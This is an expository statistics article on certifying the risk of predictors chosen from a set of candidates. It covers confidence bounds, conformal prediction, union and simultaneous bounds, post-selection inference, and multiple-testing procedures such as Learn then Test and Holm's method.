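# Statistical risk guarantees over a set of candidate predictors

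## Certifying one fixed predictor, and what changes when there are many

A statistical risk guarantee is an upper limit on how often, or how badly, a predictor will err on future cases. A developer computes it from a sample of past cases, and it holds with a stated probability. The predictor can be almost anything that turns an input into an output, such as a classifier of medical scans, a language model at one temperature setting, or a rule that forwards hard questions to a more expensive model. Computing the guarantee requires no assumptions about how the predictor works or how good it is.

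Most such guarantees cover one predictor, fixed before anyone looks at the sample, but real projects usually have several. A developer might train a dozen models and keep the best, try a hundred settings of a confidence threshold, or run a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models. Each model, threshold setting or complete decision policy that somebody could use is a *candidate*, and the K candidates form the *candidate set*. The *chooser* is whoever or whatever picks among them, whether a developer, a router, a user, or an adversary who wants the system to fail. A guarantee over a candidate set is meant to hold after the choice, and whether it does depends on who chooses and what the chooser has seen.

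### Loss, risk and the calibration sample

The *loss* is the error on one case, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Other losses can take values in between, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that an image model misses. The *risk*, written R, is the average loss over the whole population of cases. A limit on the risk does not guarantee any single prediction, so a predictor with a risk of 1% can still be wrong about the next patient.

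Nobody can observe R directly, but a developer can compute the empirical risk R̂, which is the average loss on a *calibration sample* of n labelled cases not used in training.

Inferring R from R̂ requires an assumption about how the cases are drawn. Independent sampling means that every case, past or future, is drawn independently from the same distribution. *Exchangeability* is weaker, and requires only that shuffling the calibration and future cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Cases drawn without replacement from a finite pool are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives another example, in which two binary values are (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the values leaves these probabilities unchanged, but the values differ with probability 3/4,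 rather than the 1/2 that independence would give. Both assumptions fail when the population changes, so a calibration sample from one hospital supports no guarantee about another hospital with different patients.

### An upper confidence bound on the risk

For independent cases and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the empirical risk can fall below the true risk by luck:

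P(R̂ ≤ R − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives a certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample,

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

At δ = 0.1 the added margin is 0.107 for 100 cases and 0.034 for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give Hoeffding's bound only for illustration and recommend sharper ones. When the loss is 0 or 1, the number of errors in the sample follows a binomial distribution, so the bound can be computed from that distribution without an inequality. If the predictor makes k errors in n cases, the upper bound is the largest risk R at which k or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Bates and colleagues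 write "should always be used" for such losses. For five errors in 100 cases at δ = 0.1, it is 9.1%, compared with 15.7% for Hoeffding's bound. For losses between 0 and 1, they prefer a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that tightens when the loss varies little from case to case.

The same calculation can run as a test. Fix a risk limit α in advance and take as the null hypothesis that the predictor is bad, R > α. A *p-value* is a number computed from the sample that, if the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level u with probability at most u. Small values are therefore evidence that the predictor is good. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, derive one from Hoeffding's inequality:

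p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) when R̂ is below α, and p = 1 otherwise

If we pass a predictor whenever p ≤ δ, one whose risk is above the limit α passes with probability at most δ. In the earlier example of five errors in 100, with α = 0.1, Hoeffding's p-value is 0.61 and the exact binomial p-value is 0.058, so at δ = 0.1 the predictor passes only the exact test. A predictor that fails may still have a risk below the limit, because the sample may be too small to tell. Farzaneh and Simeone show that when the risk is below the limit, the p-value shrinks exponentially in n times the square of the gap between the risk and the limit.

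### How many error-free cases are enough

The exact bound becomes very simple when the predictor makes no errors at all on the calibration sample. If its risk were above α, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be below (1 − α)ⁿ. Certifying a risk of at most α with confidence 1 − δ requires this chance to be no larger than δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 21.9, so 22 error-free cases suffice. Hoeffding's bound would need 116 for the same claim, and its disadvantage grows as the limit gets stricter:

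| Risk limit α (with δ = 0.1 and no errors) | Cases needed, exact bound | Cases needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 116 |
| 5% | 45 | 461 |
| 1% | 230 | 11,513 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 1,151,293 |

For small α, the exact number of cases required is close to ln(1/δ)/α. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles that number, while a risk limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases. A developer who plans for one error instead of none needs 38 cases rather than 22.

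### Split conformal prediction

An upper confidence bound assesses a predictor without changing it. Conformal prediction instead replaces the predictor's single answer with a set of possible answers just large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability 1 − α.

The usual version, split conformal prediction, begins with a score s(x, y) that is large when y is an unusual answer for input x. For a model f that predicts a number, the score is often the distance |y − f(x)|. The developer computes the score of each of the n calibration cases, using its true answer. The cutoff q̂ is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, for example, it is the 90th smallest. For a new input x, the *conformal prediction set* contains every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂. With the distance score, this set is the interval f(x) ± q̂.

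The proof ranks the new case's score, computed with its true but still unknown answer, among the n calibration scores. If the cases are exchangeable and the score function came from other data, all n + 1 scores are exchangeable. Barring ties, the new score is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n + 1). The rounding rule makes this probability at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it.

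The argument holds for a model of any quality, so a poor model still gets 90% coverage, though its sets may be too wide to be useful. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that, without ties, the coverage probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). With eight or fewer calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is larger than n, so the only valid set contains every possible answer.

### Holding for most samples, or on average over them

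"With 90% probability" means something different in the two certificates. For the upper confidence bound, the probability is over the draw of the calibration sample alone. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the risk can exceed the limit only if the calibration sample is a bad one, which happens with probability at most δ. Conformal prediction offers *marginal coverage*, which averages over both calibration samples and future cases. A developer has only one calibration sample, and the coverage it gives may be above or below that average.

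For independent cases without ties, and when (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, the coverage that one calibration sample of size n gives on future cases follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). This distribution has mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about three percentage points. About 46% of calibration samples lead to coverage below 90%, and about 16% to coverage below 87%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to just under one point.

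Experiments show the same scatter. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the average guarantee from coverage to any bounded loss that shrinks as the set grows. One experiment used images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 0.1 on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean risk was 0.0987, within the limit as the theory requires, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. Some of that spread is noise from the 781 test images, but a mean so close to the limit implies that many individual splits exceeded it.

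A developer can get the stronger kind of coverage by using a stricter cutoff. In the example with 99 cases, taking the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th makes the coverage at least 90% for at least 90% of calibration samples. This makes the sets wider and requires a stronger assumption. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the high-probability guarantee needs independent cases, because the calibration quantiles have to settle near the true ones as n grows. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits Vladimir Vovk with the first such result for the split method, in 2012.

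### Fifty candidates instead of one

All of these certificates assume that the predictor was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration sample. This assumption fails when a developer computes a certificate for each of many candidates and then uses one that passed.

Farzaneh and Simeone calculate how testing many candidates raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose 50 candidates all have risk above the limit, and each gets an independent test with a 1% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. In practice the candidates usually share one calibration sample, so the tests are not independent. The chance can then be anywhere from 1%, if all the candidates falsely pass on the same samples, to 50%, if no two falsely pass on the same sample.

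Choosing the candidate with the lowest empirical risk makes a bound designed for one fixed predictor less reliable, because the choice favours lucky test results as well as low true risk. If 50 candidates each have a true risk of exactly 10% and each is tested on its own 100 cases, the chance that at least one makes four errors or fewer is about 70%. For four errors in 100, the exact upper bound at 90% confidence is 7.8%. A developer who reports the winner's bound will therefore, more often than not, certify a risk below 8% for a predictor that errs 10% of the time. The formula is correct for a single predictor fixed in advance, but it doesn't account for selecting the best of 50 results.

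This is *selection bias*, and it also appears in ordinary tuning. Farzaneh and Simeone repeatedly split a real dataset and used each split to choose the regularisation strength of a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. They set a risk limit of 0.2 and tolerated exceeding it 10% of the time. Settings chosen for the lowest empirical risk exceeded the limit more often than that, while those chosen by a rule that allowed for sampling error stayed within the 10%.

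Conformal sets have the same problem for a different reason. In a textbook exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a user builds a conformal set for each of two models and keeps the set from the model with the lower error on the calibration sample. The coverage guarantee no longer applies, because the rank argument requires the new case and the calibration cases to be interchangeable, and only the calibration cases were used to pick the model. The chosen model's scores happened to be small on those n cases, so a new score tends to rank higher than it would by chance. *Conformal prediction after efficiency-oriented model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) describes the same loss of coverage when the user keeps the model with the narrowest sets, as most users would want to do.

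### Pointwise and simultaneous guarantees

Write Rⱼ for the risk of candidate j and Uⱼ for the upper bound that a procedure computes for it. The bounds can hold in two senses:

- A *pointwise guarantee*: for each candidate j taken alone, P(Rⱼ ≤ Uⱼ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- A *simultaneous guarantee*: P(Rⱼ ≤ Uⱼ for every j from 1 to K) ≥ 1 − δ.

The formulas differ only in whether "every" is outside or inside the probability. Under a pointwise guarantee, each candidate's bound can fail on a different set of calibration samples, so someone who chooses after looking at the results can end up, on each sample, with a candidate whose bound fails. A simultaneous guarantee limits the probability that any of the K bounds fails to at most δ. On all other samples every bound holds, including the chosen candidate's, whatever the reason for the choice. This requires either a wider margin, which grows with K, or a multiple-testing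 procedure, which applies a joint standard to all the tests.

A pointwise guarantee can be enough even after the developer has looked at data, for example if some data were held back for the test. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (Baghi, 2026) studies systems that can acquire further inputs, such as additional electrocardiogram leads, before they answer or decline. Its method splits the calibration cases in half, chooses a confidence cutoff on one half by any rule, and tests that cutoff once on the other half with the exact binomial bound. Only one candidate is tested, so no correction is needed. But only half of the cases count towards the certificate. A 10% limit requires at least 22 cases even when none are errors, so half of a small sample may not be enough.

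The other way works when the candidates come in a known order of risk. Bates and colleagues consider prediction sets that grow with a single setting λ, so the risk never rises as λ increases. Their rule chooses the smallest λ for which the upper bound is below α at that setting and at every larger one. Let λ* be the setting where the risk is exactly α. The chosen setting can have risk above α only if it is below λ*, and the rule can choose such a setting only if the upper bound at λ* is below α, the true risk there. With a pointwise bound, this happens with probability at most δ. The rule searches a continuum of settings, but it only needs the bound to hold at λ*. The argument fails without the ordering, as Bates and colleagues note, and separately trained models have no such ordering.

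### What the chooser may have seen

Choosers differ in what they know, or control, at the moment of choice. In order of increasing power, a chooser may have seen or may control:

1. Nothing: the choice of candidate does not depend on the calibration sample or on the case at hand.
2. The calibration results: a developer compares the candidates on the calibration sample and then picks one.
3. The individual input: a router or a user picks a candidate separately for each request.
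4. The input distribution itself: the chooser also influences which inputs arrive.

Each step down this list demands a stronger guarantee than the one before.

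## Bounding the risk of every candidate at once

The simplest way to get a simultaneous guarantee is to choose the K upper bounds so that their failure probabilities add up to at most δ.

### The union bound

For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−2nt²) that the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than t. The chance that this happens to at least one of K candidates is never larger than the sum of the K separate chances:

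P(Rⱼ > R̂ⱼ + t for some j) ≤ K · exp(−2nt²)

This step is the *union bound*. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a simultaneous guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Rⱼ ≤ R̂ⱼ + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ) for every j from 1 to K

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, K, because it depends on K only through its logarithm. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.034 for one candidate, 0.056 for 50 and 0.090 for a million.

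The same correction, called the Bonferroni correction, works with any pointwise bound. Each bound is computed at δ/K instead of δ. The last column of the table shows the exact binomial bound with this correction.

| Candidates K (δ = 0.1) | Margin with 1,000 cases | Cases needed for a margin of 0.034 | Error-free cases needed to certify a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 1,000 | 22 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 2,700 | 59 |
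| 1,000 | 0.068 | 4,000 | 88 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.090 | 7,000 | 153 |

In the earlier example, 50 candidates each err 10% of the time, and the winner made four errors in 100 cases. Its uncorrected bound was 7.8%, which is below the true error rate. Using δ/50 instead of δ raises the exact bound to 13.2%, which is above it. Learn then Test, a framework that tests candidates against a fixed risk limit, includes the same division of δ by K as its simplest option.

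The union bound needs no assumption about how the candidates' errors are related. It requires that the K candidates were fixed before anyone looked at the calibration sample, and that each separate bound is accurate at very small failure probabilities. Exact binomial bounds meet the second requirement, but simulated bounds may not. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports a bound at confidence 1 − 0.005/27 based on only 18 simulated draws, which is too few to rely on.

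A developer could avoid the correction by splitting the sample in half, as Baghi does. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the two methods give the same margin when K = 1/δ. At δ = 0.1, correcting on the full sample gives the tighter bound for fewer than ten candidates, and splitting does for more than ten. Correcting also lets the developer use every case to choose. Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, point out that an analyst who splits can try several random splits and report the one they like best, which brings selection bias back.

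Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, show how much the correction widens the interval in a real comparison. They asked how much accuracy a pool of eight language models would gain over its best single model if a perfect router picked a correct answer whenever any model gave one. They had to identify the best single model on the same questions they used to measure the gain. On 300 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, the measured gain was 9.7 percentage points. An interval that ignored this selection ran from 6.6 to 13.6 points, while the corrected interval ran from 1.6 to 18.1. The corrected intervals were also more than twice as wide on three other benchmarks.

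Most of that extra width comes from the way the corrected method computes the interval, not from having eight candidates. It bounds the pool's accuracy and each model's accuracy separately and then combines the margins, while the uncorrected method uses the difference on each question. By a normal approximation, the corrected ARC-Challenge interval would still be about 13 points wide if the pool were compared with only one model.

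### Why similar candidates cost less

The union bound adds the failure probabilities as if no two bounds ever failed on the same sample, but the bounds for similar candidates tend to fail together. If 50 candidates are copies of one model, their bounds all fail on the same samples, so the probability that at least one fails is the same as for a single candidate.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers then calculated how many models a developer could test on 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value. For models with 75.6%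 accuracy, the ordinary union bound gives 257,397 models. Taking the similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

Dividing the number of models, K, by four in Hoeffding's formula narrows the margin by about 4% at this scale, because the margin depends on K only through its logarithm. The improvement matters more for small samples and very similar candidates.

A developer can capture it without measuring similarity directly, by estimating how large the worst of the K errors is likely to be:

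1. Draw n cases at random, with replacement, from the calibration sample, and use the same draw for all candidates.
2. For each candidate, compute how far its empirical risk on the draw falls below its empirical risk on the original sample, in units of its standard error.
3. Record the largest of these K deviations.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and let c be the value that the largest deviation stays below in a share 1 − δ of the draws.

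The upper bound for candidate j is then R̂ⱼ plus c times its standard error. All candidates must share the same draws so that similar candidates still tend to err together. If the errors are roughly normal and δ = 0.1, c is 1.28 for a single candidate and also for 50 identical ones. For 50 candidates with independent errors, c is 2.86, barely below the 2.88 from the union bound. The union bound is therefore loose only to the extent that candidates are alike. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) uses a variant that leaves the cases in place and multiplies their errors by random numbers, which are also shared across candidates.

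Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, applied a related method to a breast cancer dataset. They trained 100 versions of a linear classifier that differed only in regularisation strength, kept the six most promising, and tested these on 175 held-out cases, where all six were 96.0% accurate. For a single model fixed in advance, the 95% lower confidence bound on accuracy would have been 92.9%. A correction that treated the six models as independent lowered the bound to 91.3%. Using shared draws lowered it only to 92.8%, because the six models were nearly identical.

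Resampling with shared draws gives a weaker guarantee than Hoeffding's inequality or the exact binomial bound, which hold at every sample size. It is only approximately correct, and the approximation improves as n grows. In simulations with 50 to 150 test cases, Rink and Brannath's bounds reached the intended confidence in most settings. Their method fails when a model makes no errors on the test cases, because every redrawn sample then has no errors either. They suggest using the exact binomial bound in that case.

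### Infinite candidate sets

A confidence threshold can take any value between 0 and 1, so the number of candidates, K, is infinite and a bound that contains ln K gives no guarantee. The bound can instead use the number of different patterns of right and wrong that the candidates can produce on the n cases. If a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, moving the threshold past one case's confidence changes the outcome for that case alone, so 1,000 cases allow at most 1,001 patterns.

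The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this richness. For candidates that output yes or no, it is the largest number d such that the candidates can label some set of d cases in all 2ᵈ possible ways. A set of candidates with VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)ᵈ patterns on n cases when n is at least d. A term of about d · ln(en/d) therefore replaces ln K in the margin, with larger constants. Thresholds on a single score have d = 1, and linear classifiers with p features and an intercept have d = p + 1.

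*Rademacher complexity* measures the same richness for a particular population of cases. Give every case a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the candidate whose losses match the signs best. The complexity 𝓡 is the average, over signs and samples, of the best match, where a match is the mean of sign times loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate in the set satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + 2𝓡 + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

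If a set is rich enough to produce every pattern of errors, 𝓡 is 1/2 and the bound exceeds 1. This is usually true of the set of all networks that a large architecture can represent. The measures are more useful for choosing among thresholds or simple combinations of the outputs of models that are already trained.

Even then, general-purpose measures can be very loose. For thresholds on one score, with 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, counting patterns to bound 𝓡 gives a margin of about 0.27. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which is specific to thresholds, gives 0.034 for the whole continuum of thresholds at once. This is the same margin as for one fixed candidate, because neighbouring thresholds are so similar. PAC-Bayes bounds also handle infinite sets, but they bound an average risk over the candidates.

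### Valid after every selection means valid for all at once

Simultaneous bounds may seem excessive for someone who will use only one candidate. Kuchibhotla and colleagues prove that nothing weaker is enough if the method of choice is left open. They were studying linear regression, in which an analyst looks at the data before deciding which variables to include, but their proof uses no property of regression. Applied to upper bounds U₁ to U_K on the risks of K candidates, the theorem makes two statements equivalent:

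- For every rule that uses the data to pick a candidate, the picked candidate's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
- All K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

One direction is the familiar argument for simultaneous guarantees: whenever all K bounds hold, so does the picked candidate's.

For the other direction, suppose the first statement holds. It covers every selection rule, including one that uses the true risks to pick a candidate whose bound fails whenever there is one. The bound on this rule's pick holds only when all K bounds hold. Since the first statement says that the pick's bound holds with probability 1 − δ, all K bounds must hold together with probability 1 − δ.

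The approach goes back to *Valid Post-Selection Inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013), which reduced inference after variable selection to simultaneous inference. It assumed normally distributed errors with constant variance, but Kuchibhotla and colleagues later dropped both assumptions. Berk and colleagues also showed that the worst case resembles real behaviour, since an analyst who searches all models for the most statistically significant effect needs the full simultaneous correction. When no variable has a real effect, this search finds the largest error without any knowledge of the truth.

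Their regression problem also shows that a raw count of candidates can be misleading. Ten variables can form 1,023 different models, with 5,120 coefficients. But if the variables are uncorrelated, each variable's coefficient is the same in every model that includes it, so only ten coefficients are distinct. The simultaneous margin, measured in standard errors, grows like √(2 ln p) for p uncorrelated variables, but as fast as a multiple of √p for some correlated sets.

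Even a chooser who does not know the true risks may know more about them than one could learn from the calibration sample. A customer could have a large labelled dataset of its own, or an attacker might have spent weeks probing each model for weaknesses. *Post-Selection Inference for Network Structure* (2026) notes that the first half of the argument extends to selection rules that use any additional data. Simultaneous bounds hold whatever the chooser knows, so the developer does not have to guess.

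The theorem's probability is an average over all samples, so it gives no guarantee for just the samples on which a particular candidate is chosen. Suppose a rule picks candidate 7 on 5% of samples. Candidate 7's bound could be false on every one of them without breaking a 90% guarantee. The theorem also applies only when one candidate is chosen and used for every input. Choosing separately for each input creates a new policy, whose risk can be higher than that of any candidate.

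### A cheaper bound when the selection rule is known

Often we know that the developer will use the candidate with the lowest empirical risk. In that case, candidates that had no realistic chance of being chosen should not loosen the bound. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) makes this idea rigorous by correcting only for the candidates that could plausibly have been chosen.

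Their method sets aside a small part ν of the failure probability δ to identify the plausible winners. With Hoeffding's inequality, these are the candidates whose empirical risk is within 4w of the lowest, where

w = √( ln(2K/ν) / (2n) )

If M candidates qualify, the bound for the winner is an ordinary one-candidate bound computed at failure probability (δ − ν)/M. The factor of 4 allows for two sources of error. The true risks may differ from the measured ones by up to w, and the risks measured on a fresh sample may differ from the true ones by up to another w. Each candidate's measured risk could therefore shift by up to 2w, and the gap between two candidates by up to 4w.

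The guarantee holds even though the developer uses the data to decide how many candidates to correct for, which could otherwise introduce selection bias. The proof uses a fixed set, the candidates that could plausibly win given the true risks. With probability at least 1 − ν, this set contains the actual winner and lies inside the set that the developer computes. The correction for the computed set is then at least as strict as a correction for the fixed set, and a correction for the fixed set fails with probability at most δ − ν. The total probability of failure is therefore at most δ.

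How much the method narrows the winner's margin depends heavily on the sample size. With 50 candidates, 1,000 cases, δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, 4w is 0.27, so the method excludes only candidates whose measured risk is more than 27 percentage points above the winner's. If five candidates remain, the winner's margin falls from 0.056 to 0.045. If all 50 remain, the margin rises slightly, because the part of δ used for screening, ν, is no longer available for the final bound. With 100,000 cases, the cutoff shrinks to 2.7 percentage points, and the method can exclude candidates that are only moderately worse than the winner. The same idea works for infinite sets, where the margin then depends mostly on the complexity of the near-winners instead of the full set.

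Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, later developed a version specifically for choosing the best candidate. It has no ν to set, and its interval approaches the uncorrected one as the gap between the winner and the other candidates grows. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) attributes the newer method's advantage over the earlier one to its use of properties of the selection rule.

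That is also the weakness of both methods. Zrnic and Fithian acknowledge that full simultaneous inference is more robust when readers cannot see how the researcher chose. A developer might announce that the model with the lowest risk wins, then quietly choose a cheaper one with a somewhat higher measured risk. The locally simultaneous bound was computed for the winner and gives no guarantee about the cheaper model. Protecting against an adversary, who follows no announced rule, requires full simultaneous inference.

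### Everything the chooser can reach

A simultaneous guarantee covers only the K candidates in the set. Berk et al. and Kuchibhotla et al. both require the analyst to specify the full range of models before examining the data. An analyst who declares ten variables may search every combination of them, but may not add products of variables after seeing the results. Likewise, a developer who has certified 50 models has not certified the average of the best two.

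The set of candidates can be enormous even when the developer tests only a few dozen models. If each new model depends on how the earlier ones scored, different scores would have led to different models. Mania and colleagues therefore apply the union bound to the whole tree of models that the developer might have reached.

Certificates from different sources raise the same problem. Suppose 50 companies each certify their own system at δ = 0.1, using separate calibration samples. Each company follows a valid procedure, but none corrects for the other 49. If the errors are independent and each certificate has the full 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Someone who can tell which certificates are false will therefore almost always be able to choose a system with a false one.

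The true chance of at least one false certificate depends on the type of bound. Suppose all 50 systems have a true risk of 10%. With 100 cases each and the exact binomial bound, each certificate is false with probability 5.8%, and the chance of at least one false certificate is about 95%. With 1,000 cases each and Hoeffding's looser bound, each is false with probability about 0.01%, and the chance of at least one is about 0.5%. Hoeffding's bound is so conservative at low risks that it happens to protect all 50 certificates at once, even though it was applied to each one separately.

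The union bound also limits how wrong a false certificate can be. With 1,000 cases per system, each company adds a margin of 0.034, while a simultaneous guarantee for all 50 systems would add 0.056. So with at least 90% probability, no system's true risk exceeds its certified limit by more than the difference, 2.2 percentage points. With 100 cases per system, the difference is 6.9 points. A buyer who knows the number of systems and the sample sizes can add this difference to every certified limit to get a simultaneous guarantee without new tests.

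However, the buyer has to count every system that was tested, including those with unpublished results. If 500 companies ran the test and only the 50 with the best results published them, those 50 were already selected from 500, so the correction must use K = 500. This raises the simultaneous margin for 1,000 cases from 0.056 to 0.065. The buyer cannot learn how many companies ran the test from the published certificates alone.

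## Testing candidates and keeping those that pass

A simultaneous bound gives a number for every candidate, which is more than many developers need. If a contract or regulator has already set the risk limit α, they only need to know which candidates are below it. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses one statistical test per candidate to determine this. The method doesn't require knowing how the candidates rank by risk, so it works for separately trained models, prompts and routing policies as well as for thresholds.

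### From p-values to a certified set

Learn then Test assumes independent calibration cases and has four steps:

1. Before looking at the calibration sample, fix the K candidates, the risk limit α and the failure probability δ. The null hypothesis for candidate j is that it is bad, Rⱼ > α.
2. Compute a p-value pⱼ for each candidate from the calibration sample.
3. Give all K p-values to a procedure that keeps the *family-wise error rate* (FWER) at or below δ. The FWER is the probability that at least one bad candidate passes.
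4. The candidates that pass form the *certified set*. Use any one of them.

For losses anywhere between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value:

p = min{ exp(−n · h(min(R̂, α), α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) }

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n cases when each case is an error with probability α, and ⌈nR̂⌉ is the total measured loss, rounded up. The first term is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality. The second is a binomial probability multiplied by e, about 2.72, because losses can take values other than 0 and 1.

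In the earlier example of five errors in 100 cases with α = 0.1, the first term is 0.19 and the second is 0.16, so p = 0.16. The simple Hoeffding p-value was 0.61. The exact binomial p-value was 0.058, and it is still the better choice when the loss is always 0 or 1.

### Why the chooser may pick any member

The main theorem of Learn then Test is about the worst member of the certified set:

P(the largest Rⱼ in the certified set ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

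The proof follows from the definition of the FWER. The certified set contains a bad candidate with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ all its members are good, including the worst one.

The theorem holds however a member is chosen from the set. A developer can take the cheapest member, or the one that did best on the same calibration cases used to certify it. An adversary who knows every true risk would take a bad member whenever there is one, and would succeed with probability equal to the FWER. Protecting against this adversary therefore requires controlling the FWER. The false discovery rate is a weaker criterion that limits only the expected share of bad members, so it can leave some for the adversary to choose.

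The adversary still has to pick one member and use it for every input, and the inputs must come from the same population as the calibration cases.

A developer could also use simultaneous bounds to build a certified set, keeping every candidate with Uⱼ ≤ α. With the Bonferroni correction, both approaches certify the same candidates. Testing can certify more with a procedure that allocates δ more efficiently. However, the developer has to fix α in advance and learns only that a certified candidate's risk is below α, not how far below.

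Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried the other approach, using a carefully optimised bound that holds for all candidates at once. In one simulation with 5,000 cases, 1,000 threshold settings and α = 0.2, this bound certified no settings, while two testing procedures certified settings as high as 0.56.

### Bonferroni, Holm and fixed-sequence testing

Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and a developer tests five thresholds, from A, the most cautious, to E, the least cautious. The table uses invented p-values and δ = 0.1. Each of the last three columns gives the largest p-value that would pass and whether the threshold passes.

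| Candidate | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence, A to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | 0.020, pass | 0.025, pass | 0.100, pass |
| B | 0.004 | 0.020, pass | 0.020, pass | 0.100, pass |
| C | 0.022 | 0.020, fail | 0.033, pass | 0.100, pass |
| D | 0.060 | 0.020, fail | 0.050, fail | 0.100, pass |
| E | 0.300 | 0.020, fail | not reached | 0.100, fail |

**Bonferroni** compares every p-value with δ/K, here 0.1/5 = 0.02, and certifies A and B.

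**Holm's procedure** sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. It certifies A, B and C. To see why the rising limits are safe, suppose m of the K candidates are bad. When the procedure reaches the first bad one, it has certified at most the K − m good ones, so the limit at that point is at most δ/m. Certifying a bad candidate therefore requires at least one of the m bad candidates to have a p-value of δ/m or less, which happens with probability at most δ.

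Holm's procedure certifies every candidate that Bonferroni does, and it also needs no assumption about how the candidates' errors are related, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni. The gain from using Holm's procedure is often small, though. With 50 candidates, its limit doubles only after 25 of them have passed.

**Fixed-sequence testing** tests the candidates in an order the developer chose before seeing the calibration sample. It compares each p-value with the full δ and stops at the first failure. In the order A to E, it certifies A, B, C and D. No correction for K is necessary, because a false pass can happen only if the first bad candidate in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ.

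Any order fixed in advance is valid, but a poor one can stop the procedure before it certifies anything, as happens if the developer starts with E. When the best region is unknown, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the sequence and dividing δ among them.

In one experiment, a system listed the objects in photographs, with a limit of 50% on the average share of false labels. They tested 1,001 thresholds on 4,000 images. The median list had six labels under fixed-sequence testing and five under the Bonferroni correction.

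### Passing the failure probability along a graph

*Graphical testing*, which Bretz and colleagues developed for clinical trials, includes all three procedures as special cases or improves on them. Each candidate i starts with its own share δᵢ of the failure probability, and the shares add up to δ. Arrows between candidates carry weights, where gᵢⱼ is the fraction of candidate i's share that goes to candidate j if i passes. The weights leaving a candidate add up to at most 1. The procedure then repeats three steps:

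1. Find any candidate i with pᵢ ≤ δᵢ, and certify it. If there is none, stop.
2. Add δᵢ · gᵢⱼ to the share of every remaining candidate j.
3. Remove i and reconnect the arrows around it, so that the weight from k to j becomes (gₖⱼ + gₖᵢ gᵢⱼ) / (1 − gₖᵢ gᵢₖ).

Fixed-sequence testing is the graph in which the first candidate starts with all of δ and each arrow leads to the next candidate with weight 1. Holm's procedure is the graph in which all candidates start with equal shares of δ and are connected by arrows of equal weight. In the table, B passes first, and its share of 0.02 is split equally among the other four candidates. Each then has 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025, which is Holm's second limit.

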